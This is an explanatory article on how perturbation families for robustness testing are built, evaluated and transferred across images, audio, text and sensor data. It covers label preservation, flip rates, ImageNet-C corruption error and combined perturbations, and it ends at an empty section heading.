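# Hand-built and automatically generated perturbation families for robustness testing, and how well they transfer between images, audio, text and other data

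## What a perturbation family is and what it is used for

A robustness test changes a machine-learning model's inputs in ways that should not change the correct answer, and measures the effect on the outputs. For example, a slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a typo in a question leaves its meaning the same. Each defined change of this kind, such as blur, a pitch shift or a typo, is called a perturbation, and the strength at which it is set is called its severity. A perturbation family is a set of perturbations, with their severities, used together for one purpose. Families differ between modalities, which are kinds of data such as photographs, speech, text or motion-sensor readings.

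A perturbation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer to the task unchanged. Whether it does depends on both the task and the change. Removing the colour from a photograph preserves the label if the model has to tell dogs from cats, but not if it has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

In a hand-built family, people choose and write the operations and their severities. In a searched family, an algorithm selects or combines operations from a fixed list that people wrote. In a generated family, a trained model produces the changes without using written operations. Most experience with all three comes from photographs, so anyone who works with speech or text has to ask how much of it applies there. Much of the evidence on that question comes from experiments that trained models on perturbed data, which are easy to misread as experiments that tested models on it.

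### A photograph, a sound clip and a sentence

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests photographs with changes that cameras and weather produce, such as the grainy noise of low light, the blur of a moving camera, fog, and JPEG compression. Its ImageNet-C benchmark has five severities of each. Perturbations with the same severity number can differ in difficulty, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does.

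Sound has a more natural scale. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) adds recorded background noise to clean speech at signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 30, 20 and 10 decibels. A lower ratio means louder noise, so 10 decibels is the harshest setting. It also adds echo and changes the pitch and tempo. A speech recogniser should produce the same transcript each time, but a pitch shift would change the correct answer if the task were to name a musical note.

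A change to a sentence can be tiny, such as turning "What is the capital of France" into "What Is The Capital Of France" or adding a second space between two words. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 such edits and explains that they can matter because a language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an edit that a reader hardly notices can alter that sequence. Severity is harder to define for text than for noise. One can count typos or changed characters, but a single swapped word may do more damage than ten extra spaces.

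### Ordinary and adversarial perturbations

All of these examples are ordinary perturbations, which are fixed without reference to any particular model, whereas an adversarial perturbation is found by optimising against one. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a different measure of robustness for each. For a classifier f and an input x with correct label y, robustness to ordinary perturbations is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the changes c in the family and ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that any added change δ under a set size can produce.

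The speech benchmark contains both ordinary and adversarial perturbations. For the adversarial ones, Shah and colleagues used the target model's gradients to adjust a faint sound added to a recording, step by step, until the transcript was as wrong as possible. In a second version, they optimised one sound over a separate set of recordings and then added it to every test recording. This is still adversarial, though it resembles adding ordinary background noise, because the sound's waveform depends on the model under attack. They could publish most of the ordinary perturbed recordings as a dataset, but anyone testing a new model has to compute the attacks again. An attack made for one model sometimes works on another, but it doesn't measure the second model's worst case.

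### Testing, averaging and training

A perturbation used in a test should expose errors. It must be label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the correct answer unchanged, or some correct responses will be counted as errors. If the test is meant to predict behaviour in use, the perturbation should also resemble something that happens in use. These demands can conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) studied synthetic weather and lighting and found that hand-written effects kept the content of the scene but looked artificial, while generative models failed mostly by altering the content.

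Averaging has the opposite aim. In test-time augmentation, a model predicts on several perturbed copies of one input and the user averages the predictions:

p(y | x) = (1/N) × [p(y | T₁(x)) + … + p(y | T_N(x))]

where T₁ to T_N are the perturbations. This reduces errors if the copies lead the model astray in different directions, so that the mistakes cancel. If the copies all push the prediction the same way, more of them will not help. A perturbation that exposes many errors is therefore good material for a test and, usually, poor material for an average.

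Averaging predictions over perturbed copies of an image can sharply reduce accuracy. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested four models on three collections of medical images, averaging predictions over 50 copies altered by ordinary flips, rotations, crops and changes of colour or sharpness. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. The largest fall was from 87.0% to 55.4%, on images of bowel tissue, and the one gain was 1.6 points. The study was small, its images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the models had seen no perturbed images in training, so it is weak evidence about larger images or models that had. Medeiros attributes much of the loss to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics stored during training. That cannot be the whole explanation, since two simpler models without this step also lost about 8 and 9 points on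 blood-cell images.

The other example, *iStructTab* (2026), describes a model that combines skin photographs with tabular data. Taking a majority vote over five mildly perturbed copies cut the model's accuracy from 85.17% to 68.95%, and about 42% of the items changed label at least once. The vote failed as an averaging method, but the perturbations were useful as a robustness test because they exposed many unstable predictions.

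Training uses perturbed copies as extra examples, usually with their original labels. Even unrealistic changes can help. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured how many additional real images would give the same gain as a given augmentation (the use of perturbed copies in training or averaging). With 50,000 real images, a strong random mixture of operations gave the same gain as about 100,000 more. Its benefit shrank as the amount of real data grew, whereas horizontally flipped images, which look like ordinary photographs, kept helping up to about 350,000 images.

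In a cleaner experiment, they built ten classes, each consisting of one image in every possible rotation. Rotation cannot produce a mirror image, so the classes contained no mirrored copies, yet training on mirrored copies still improved accuracy. However, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), a style-changing augmentation that produced no images close to the originals did not improve robustness.

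Because the aims differ, a family tuned for one use can be wrong for another. In *Greedy Policy Search*, Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) took an image classifier trained on a strong random mixture of perturbations and averaged its predictions over that same mixture. Averaging over plain scaling, cropping and flipping instead gave better accuracy. The best perturbation strength for averaging also differed from the best for training, so they searched for a separate averaging family.

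Several later experiments use contrastive learning, which trains a model without labels. It makes two altered copies of each input and trains the model to give copies of the same input similar internal representations and copies of different inputs dissimilar ones. The choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which differences the model ignores, as labels otherwise would. If the copies differ in colour, the model learns to disregard colour, which helps with some later tasks and hurts with others. Even when researchers use contrastive learning results to rank perturbations, those results measure the perturbations' effect in training.

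### From training results to tests

If adding a perturbation to the training data makes a model worse, the perturbation may be changing the correct answer. For example, flipping a picture of the letter b produces something close to a d, so a model trained on the flipped picture with the label "b" learns something false. Such a perturbation would also be a bad test. Harm in training is therefore a reason to suspect that a perturbation changes the correct answer, but it isn't proof, because training can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the label.

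Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct evidence in *Affinity and Diversity*. They studied 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) and 223 on the larger ImageNet. They first applied each augmentation to validation images and recorded how far a normally trained model's accuracy fell, which is a robustness test. Then they trained a model with that augmentation. Among the augmentations that improved training, the drop in the robustness test was a poor predictor of the gain from training. For example, rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees lowered the normally trained model's accuracy by more than 15 points in the test, but raised accuracy by more than 2 points when used in training.

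Timing alone could reverse a perturbation's effect on accuracy. Turning every training image upside down, which doesn't change what the image shows, cut accuracy by almost 50% when it continued throughout training. When it stopped after the first third, the model finished above its normal accuracy.

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, offer a case with checked labels. They tested models that find the right place to click in a screenshot, after restyling the web page, zooming out to 70% or shrinking the text. People reviewed every test item and kept it only if the target was still correctly marked and the instruction still clear. The researchers then trained one of the models on the same kinds of change, and on average it got worse. But training on ordinary screenshots from other datasets made it worse as well, so the likelier culprit is the training recipe, which adjusted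 only 0.042% of the model's parameters. (Another model, not a person, had filtered the training copies, so some wrong labels may have slipped in.)

The effect of an augmentation also depends on which part of the network learns and on the dataset. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), one set of augmentations cut the error by about 15% on real images under diffuse light when a late layer could adapt, but had no clear effect under harsh light. With the main network frozen, the pattern reversed. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), inverting the colours in training helped on some datasets of simple shapes and hurt on a wildlife dataset.

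Some perturbations belong in a test even if training on them lowers performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on several kinds of blur slightly lowered performance, but they included four kinds of blur in their benchmark because cameras produce blurred pictures. When training on a perturbation does harm, it is sensible to check a sample of the perturbed items to see whether the answers are still correct.

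It also helps to keep the training and test families separate, since a model may do well on a test perturbation because it was trained on it. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) trains two versions of a fault detector, one without the augmentations that overlap with the test, and bases its conclusions about robustness on that version. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C images.

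### Accuracy under perturbation and flip rate

The obvious result of a test is accuracy under perturbation, the share of perturbed items that the model gets right. The change from the original accuracy can be much smaller than the share of answers that changed. Suppose a model originally gets 80 of 100 items right. Under the perturbation, 5 of those 80 become wrong and 4 of the other 20 become right. Accuracy falls by 1 point to 79%, although at least 9 answers have changed.

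The flip rate is the share of items whose predicted answer changes, here at least 9%. It could be higher. Sixteen items were wrong both times, and the model may have moved from one wrong answer to another on any of them, so the flip rate lies anywhere from 9% to 25%. With yes/no questions there is only one wrong answer and the rate is exactly 9%. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, write the relation for M items as

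M × (accuracy after − accuracy before) = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

Accuracy depends on the difference between the two counts. The flip rate depends on their sum, plus any moves between wrong answers.

Real tests show the same cancellation. In the screenshot study by Wang and colleagues, restyling the page changed 698 of 4,680 outcomes, 378 from hit to miss and 320 from miss to hit, and the net loss was not statistically significant. Zooming out changed about as many, 726, but 485 of those went from hit to miss, and accuracy clearly fell. These figures exclude clicks that moved from one wrong place to another. In text, Tran reports that swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged.

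Flip rates require no correct labels, which saves labelling work, but a model that answers "dog" to every picture has a flip rate of zero. They also need a baseline when the model's answers vary by chance. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again with the same order. Definitions also vary. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the raw share of changed answers "flip probability" and use "flip rate" for that share divided by the share for AlexNet, an early image network, so their flip rate can exceed 100%.

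### Stability as a predictor of generalisation

If stable answers are a sign that a model has learned the right features, then its stability on perturbed training data might predict how well it generalises to new data. Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) turned this idea into a score in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. They perturbed training images with flips, crops, changes of brightness and saturation, erased patches and an edge filter. If the predicted class stayed the same, the model received a penalty equal to the change in its confidence. If the class changed, it received a fixed penalty, which was larger for perturbations that leave the image's texture intact. In their best version, this penalty was 6 points for a flip, 3 for the edge filter and 12 for a flip combined with extra saturation. A higher total meant that the model was likely to generalise worse.

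The method came second in a competition on predicting generalisation. The competition's public stage had 150 models, trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The best version of the method scored 41.8 on that stage and 10.6 on the private stage. The researchers had set the penalties by experiment, which may explain part of the drop. The choice of perturbations is also questionable, because a mirrored house number is often no longer a number. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) objects more generally that input perturbations often suit one dataset and not another.

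Later work supports using the basic idea to compare whole models. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) found that a measure combining the stability of a model's predicted class with the stability of its confidence tracked accuracy closely on both familiar and shifted data. For shifted data, the paper describes the change in confidence alone as less effective.

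For deciding which individual predictions to trust, the case is much weaker. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, scored image classifiers under six mild perturbations. On clean data, the stability score picked out wrong predictions less well than the model's plain confidence did, in every family of models they tried, and for one group it took 8 to 15 times the computation. Their explanation is simple. Let γ be the lead of the winning class over the runner-up in the model's raw scores, and Δ the shift that a perturbation causes in those scores. The answer can flip only if a rival makes up the whole lead, which requires

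γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the shift. The lead is already visible in the unperturbed output. Stability can add something only through the size of the shift, and among predictions with the same lead, that size separated right from wrong hardly better than guessing.

It did add information under noise and adversarial attack, where confidence was misleading. On retinal scans, though, many wrong predictions were perfectly stable.

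## How to choose perturbations that are fair tests for a task

A perturbation is a fair test of a model on a task if it meets four conditions:

- It leaves the correct answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way.
- It can happen when people use the model.
- It comes in graded severities, from mild to harsh.
- It leaves enough information in the input to answer.

Let f*(x) be the correct answer for an input x, and let t(x) be the perturbed input. For a label-preserving perturbation, every item in the test satisfies

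f*(t(x)) = f*(x)

If the perturbation changes the answer in a known way, the tester can use it by updating the answer:

f*(t(x)) = g(f*(x))

where g is the rule for the update. Suppose the task is to draw a box around a dog, and the box runs from a to b across a photograph W pixels wide. Mirroring the photograph moves the box, which now runs from W − b to W − a. The mirrored photograph is a fair test with the new box and an unfair one with the old.

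Whether a perturbation preserves the label can depend on how well the tester carries it out. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) applies the same definition to questions about images and counts crops, background masks and small changes of brightness as label-preserving. But a crop preserves the label only if it still contains what the question is about, and that depends on the automatic method that chooses the crop. The paper also includes a control that deliberately removes the relevant part of the image. If support for the correct answer doesn't fall, the model was not using that part.

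A perturbation can also leave an input with no correct answer. Heavy blur may make a speed-limit sign that reads 30 look like an 80, or it may turn the sign into a grey disc with no readable number. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) handles this by giving f* an extra output, ⊥, for inputs that people cannot label. A fair test excludes these inputs, since a model can get them right only by luck.

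Whether a perturbation is likely to occur in use matters less if the aim is to find out what a model relies on. Few people show a model a reversed video, but doing so can reveal whether the model uses the order of events.

### What out-of-date labels do to a score

Suppose a tester perturbs 1,000 items and keeps the old labels, but the perturbation has changed the correct answer to 100 of them. A model that always answers correctly will be marked wrong on those 100 items and score 90%. A model that keeps giving the original correct answers will score 100%. Flip rates mislead in the same way, because the correct model changes 10% of its answers and the other changes none.

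More generally, let v be the share of items with an out-of-date label, a the model's accuracy on the other items, and k the share of the out-of-date items on which it repeats the old answer. Then

score = (1 − v) × a + v × k

Suppose a perturbation changes the correct answer to 10% of the test items (v = 10%), but the test still scores them against the old answers. A model that gets 95% of the unchanged items right and gives the new correct answer on all the changed ones scores 85.5%. A model that gets only 88% of the unchanged items right and gives the old answer on all the changed ones scores 89.2%, so the worse model scores higher. A larger test won't fix this, because the outdated answers consistently favor models that miss the changes.

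Invalid items have distorted a real benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a classifier that scored 73.71% on 10,000 adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 images it got wrong. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, and removing them raised the classifier's score to 79.49%. In 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The team checked only the classifier's errors, so the correction could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images it labelled "correctly" may also no longer show the labelled object.

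### Models that are too invariant

A model that ignores a change in the correct answer has a fault of its own, which an ordinary robustness test cannot detect. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that image networks are both too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and too invariant to changes that do. If f(x) is the model's answer, and the model was right to begin with, the two faults are

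too sensitive: f(t(x)) ≠ f(x), although f*(t(x)) = f*(x)

too invariant: f(t(x)) = f(x), although f*(t(x)) ≠ f*(x)

where the perturbed input still has an answer.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that reducing a model's excessive sensitivity can make its excessive invariance worse. Researchers who defend models against adversarial perturbations usually limit the size of the change and assume that any change within the limit preserves the label. To test that assumption, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. For each one, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original towards it. In one version, they changed each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, they changed as few pixels as possible, typically about 25. They made these images without using any particular model.

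Forty people then labelled the digits, with unmodified ones mixed in. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 images with limited brightness changes, and for 55 of the images with few changed pixels. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88% of these got a new label. The labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, so carelessness alone does not explain the new labels.

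One model came with a proof that it would keep at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any change within the 0.4 limit. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that turn one digit into another, and a model that keeps the original label after such a change is wrong.

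Other defended models had the same weakness. On images with a few pixels changed that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for models built to resist attacks. Training against stronger perturbations made the problem worse. Adding small rotations and shifts to that training helped, but the models trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network. The researchers ran these experiments only on small pictures of digits, because no other image task had strongly robust models at the time, and gave examples for photographs without testing them experimentally.

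They also proved that finding a measure of perturbation size that always respects labels is as hard as solving the task. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. A tester who sets a size limit therefore still has to check the labels.

More recent models show similar faults. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that answer questions about videos. It shuffled or reversed the frames in videos where the order matters, which made the original answer invalid. On questions that need outside knowledge, such as whether a repair follows the right steps, eight of the models never changed an answer that had been correct for the original video. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, changed its answer 72% of the time. A rate of exactly zero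 may mean that a model gives the same answer to all such questions. Language models have a similar problem with mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 hard problems, and every model did worse on the harder alterations. Many of the errors came from applying a memorised method that no longer fitted.

It helps to include some perturbations that change the correct answer, with labels updated to match, because a model that ignores every change will do badly on them.

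### Why a fair test can become unfair in another modality

A perturbation that works for photographs may fail the conditions on other data, for five reasons.

The axes may mean different things. If you slide a photograph of a bird upwards, it still shows the same bird. On a spectrogram the vertical axis is frequency, so sliding the picture upwards raises the pitch and could turn one species' song into another's. (Mirroring it from left to right would play the song backwards.)

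A perturbation may alter a property that the label depends on, which makes the test unfair. A brighter photograph of a cup still shows a cup. The closest equivalent for sound is a louder recording, which is not a fair test if the task is to judge whether someone is shouting.

Text and other discrete data can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Nobody will notice if every pixel in a photograph changes by 1%, but a one-character edit can turn "take 5 tablets" into "take 6 tablets".

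Recording devices fail in different ways. A wrist-worn motion sensor cannot go out of focus, but its strap can come loose, which no camera perturbation imitates. But some devices may share failures. Zendel (2023) raises this possibility in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* for cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. Both depend on light, so adding a scanner as a backup may help less than expected.

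Finally, people often set the severity of image perturbations by eye. Noise that leaves a bus easy to recognise could hide a faint heartbeat in an image of a heart trace, and a tester who cannot read heart traces wouldn't notice.

### Choosing the perturbations

Choosing fair perturbations starts with listing the factors that should not affect the answer. For a system that keeps a car in its lane, these include camera noise and sky colour, but not the road's position in the image. For text, it can be easier to list what must stay the same. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) perturb questions about images with typos and similar edits, but never change question words, negations, directions, quantities or anything containing a digit. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) accepts a label-preserving item only if it keeps the original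 numbers and answer and passes a further check. Rewordings must be checked for meaning, while for layout changes it is enough to check that every word and number is still there.

Candidate perturbations can come from the way the data is recorded, from reports of past failures and from published tests. For images, *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies a method that safety engineers use to find weak points in complex systems. Experts go through each part of the recording process and consider what would happen if something were missing, or if there were more or less of it than expected. For example, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has entries for more light sources than expected, which can overexpose the whole image or remove shadows that an algorithm needs. Nine experts spent a year on the list and found over 900 hazards, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. The method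 takes a lot of work, but it can reveal problems that nobody has yet written a perturbation for.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, took their candidates from the literature instead. Their search found 2,943 papers. They read the most cited and most recent first, and stopped when ten in a row added nothing new. This gave them 38 kinds of perturbation, which they sorted into eight groups, such as noise, blur and weather. A search like this also picks up perturbations that were convenient for other tasks. For example, the list includes black zigzag lines from a benchmark of handwritten digits, which a car's camera is unlikely to see on the road.

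They then looked at examples and removed perturbations that could make the picture useless for driving, including rotation, reflection, shearing and changes made by generative models. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, too slow for a simulator that needs a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds. This left 32 perturbations. For one of their two tasks, labelling every pixel as road, car and so on, they also dropped shifts and changes of scale, because the correct labels would have to move with the image. A tester can in principle update the labels, but the researchers judged this not feasible.

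They kept shifts for lane keeping, which is questionable. A camera would also show the road too far to the left if the car were too far to the right, and steering left would then be correct. The system completed only 20% of its runs in one simulator under this perturbation, and some of those failures may have been reasonable responses to a misleading image.

To set severities, the researchers strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, reduced it by one increment, and divided the range into five equal steps. This preserves the information needed for the task, as far as they could judge by eye, but equal increases in strength don't necessarily make the task harder by equal amounts. Phase scrambling, which jumbles an image's frequency components, ranged from harmless to severe, while changing the white balance had almost no effect on pixel labelling at any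 level.

Some perturbations leave inputs unchanged, which is also worth checking for. Wan and Wang placed typos at random and skipped short words, so some questions did not change. Of the 661,500 inputs they planned for each model, only 384,069 were different.

The driving study tested pixel labelling on rendered street scenes, and lane keeping in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The score for pixel labelling is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, so a perfect result is 1. For lane keeping it is the share of 50 runs (ten roads at five severities) that the car completed. Some of the results from Lambertenghi and colleagues are:

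| Perturbation | Pixel labelling, average overlap | Lane keeping, Udacity | Lane keeping, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise tied for the most damaging perturbation in pixel labelling but barely affected lane keeping. Snow showed the opposite pattern in the Udacity simulator but had almost no effect in the Donkey Car simulator. The simulators move the car in different ways and each had its own trained model, so the images alone don't explain the difference between the two snow results. Damage to one system is therefore a poor reason to choose a perturbation family for another. A perturbation that is valid for the task should stay in the test even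 if it did no damage elsewhere.

### Checking with people, and holding some perturbations back

Looking at a few examples is a weak check, especially if the person looking already knows the answer. Yang and colleagues more thoroughly checked the perturbations in their video test that were supposed to preserve the label. For each perturbation, they sampled 200 perturbed items and showed them to three people who did not know the original answers. These people judged whether each question was still answerable, then answered it. Under each perturbation, at least 98.5% of the items were answerable, and at least 99.5% of those kept their original answer.

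The results were worse for misleading subtitles when the researchers looked at them separately. People could answer 94.0% of the items, and 94.5% of those kept the original answer, so about 11% failed one check or the other. It isn't obvious what to do with these items, because the video still shows the right answer and the subtitles may have fooled the people checking them, just as they were meant to fool the models.

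The size of the sample limits what a check can show. Wan and Wang had two people judge 300 perturbed questions, and all 300 kept their meaning. If n items all pass, the 95% lower bound on the share of valid items, by the method they used, is

n / (n + 3.84)

which gives 98.7% for 300 items. For 50 items it would be only 93%, so a spot check of 50 could easily miss a problem that affects one item in twenty. People should also label some unperturbed items, as they did in the experiment with digits. Otherwise the tester cannot tell a bad perturbation from a question that was unclear to begin with.

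The last step is to hold some perturbations back from anyone who is training or adjusting the model. An experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows why. They trained their models further on perturbed images and then tested them in simulated weather. The overlap score in rain rose from 0.39 to 0.65, and the share of roads that the lane-keeping system completed in fog rose from 14% to 57%. These gains are only limited evidence that artificial perturbations prepare a model for more natural ones. The training perturbations included artificial fog and snow, so the weather was not entirely new. The extra training also used new roads and scenes, and the share of roads completed in clear weather rose too, from 64% to 78%. Without a model trained on the same extra material unperturbed, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

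### Combinations of perturbations

Benchmarks typically apply one perturbation at a time, as *TESTNAV* (2026) notes, but fog and motion blur can affect the same camera image. The number of combinations grows quickly. With three perturbations, each either absent or at one of five severities, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible tests. One has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

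Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, try to avoid running most of them. Their score for a test is accuracy under perturbation. If perturbations acted independently, one could multiply the scores, so that accuracies of 90% under one perturbation and 80% under another would give 72% under both. (Strictly, this works only if the model makes no errors on clean inputs. If its clean accuracy is 90% and neither perturbation does anything, the product is 81%, but the true figure is still 90%.)

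Since perturbations often interact, Arif and colleagues run all the tests with up to two perturbations and train a second model, a random forest, to predict the rest. On four image tasks and one text task, this avoided 58% to 83% of the model runs, with an aggregate error below 7%. The predictions were less reliable for harsh combinations. When all three perturbations had a severity of 3 or more, the error reached 10.9 points on the worst task. If a tester suspects that three perturbations interact in a way that no two of them do, it helps to run a few three-way tests as well.

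A combination of perturbations can also be invalid when each one is valid on its own, and adding up their severities isn't enough to tell. Arif and colleagues show two versions of one street scene whose severities both add up to 10, and judge one likely valid and the other likely not. They also tried an automatic score of how far the images depart from normal ones. They could predict the score from the simpler tests, but some images with a worse score were easier to recognise than others with a better one, so a person still has to check the combinations.

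Average accuracy can also hide failures on particular items. Wan and Wang combined five image perturbations with five text perturbations, at four severities each, which gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. They then examined the questions that a model answered correctly both unperturbed and under each perturbation alone. For two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, about 0.5% of the combined tests on these questions failed, but 26% to 29% of the questions had at least one failure. When the researchers reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance is not the main explanation.

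Testing only the harshest combinations missed many of the vulnerable questions. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum severity, 11% to 14% failed at some milder setting. One reason is that the perturbation is drawn anew at each severity, so a milder typo may land on a more important word. With 25 combined tests per question, ordering the tests based on the failures of the study's three other models found about 80% of the vulnerable questions, while starting with the harshest combinations found about two thirds.

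## How people build a family by hand

Many hand-built families for images follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They wrote 15 perturbations, called corruptions, each with five severities. They applied all 75 versions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, producing 3.75 million test images. Other researchers have copied this layout for object detection, handwritten digits, medical images and models that take images with text.

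### The perturbations and their severities

| Group | For testing | For validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Hendrycks and Dietterich name a real-world cause for almost every test perturbation. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, bit errors can cause impulse noise, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. The exception is elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the image. They also added random variation where they could, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

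The four validation perturbations let researchers tune a method without using the test perturbations. A model may train on ImageNet, any other images, ordinary augmentation such as cropping, and other distortions such as uniform noise, but not on the 15 test perturbations. This separation is imperfect because speckle noise and Gaussian blur look much like shot noise and defocus blur, so tuning on them is partly tuning to the test.

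The severities are constants in the code. In an adapted copy in the software library YAMLE, the Gaussian noise for images wider than 64 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For images of 32 pixels or less, the harshest setting is only 0.10. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted each range to run from negligible to devastating, but they give no procedure for choosing the steps and report no check that people could still recognise the objects at severity 5.

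Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each severity level changes a photograph. The increases between levels were uneven, and in a few cases a higher level changed the image less. On a measure of structural difference, elastic distortion scored 0.099 and 0.137 at severities 1 and 2, then dropped to 0.036 at severity 3. The drop probably comes from the code, which bends the whole image at severities 1 and 2, moving reference points by up to 10% or 20% of the image's width. From severity 3, it moves them by at most 2% and adds fine ripples instead. Saturation has a similar break, with severities 1 and 2 reducing the colour and severities 3 to 5 exaggerating it.

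Which of two perturbations is stronger can depend on the measure. On the structural measure, the mildest fog (0.163) changes a photograph more than the harshest Gaussian noise (0.067). On a measure that uses a neural network to assess similarity, the noise (0.664) changes it more than the fog (0.206).

### Corruption error

Since some perturbations are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a model's errors with those of AlexNet. Let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates on one perturbation at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ AlexNet's. The corruption error (CE) for that perturbation is

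CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. A model with an mCE of 100% does about as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better.

A model can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's clean error, E₀ or A₀, at every severity:

relative CE = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5A₀)

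Here is an example with invented error rates and only two perturbations. AlexNet's clean error is 40% and the new model's is 20%.

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, AlexNet | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Noise, new model | 30 | 45 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 280 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 45 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 300 |
| Fog, new model | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 180 |

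The new model's CE is 280/350 = 80% on noise and 180/300 = 60% on fog, so its mCE is 70%. The relative version subtracts 5 × 20 = 100 from the new model's sums and 5 × 40 = 200 from AlexNet's. This gives 180/150 = 120% on noise and 80/100 = 80% on fog, for a mean of 100%. The new model makes fewer errors than AlexNet, but on this measure perturbations hurt it just as much.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the perturbations unequal weight. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so ten extra points of error add about 18 points to the CE for brightness and 11 for impulse noise. Relative CE makes the imbalance larger. Brightness raised AlexNet's error by 13 points over its clean 43.5%, so the same ten points add 77 to the relative CE.

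Any model can serve as the reference, and later benchmarks have replaced AlexNet. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides by the errors of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses its own reference model and averages over 49 perturbations. Two mCE values are comparable only if they use the same reference model and the same list of perturbations.

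### Changes along a sequence of frames

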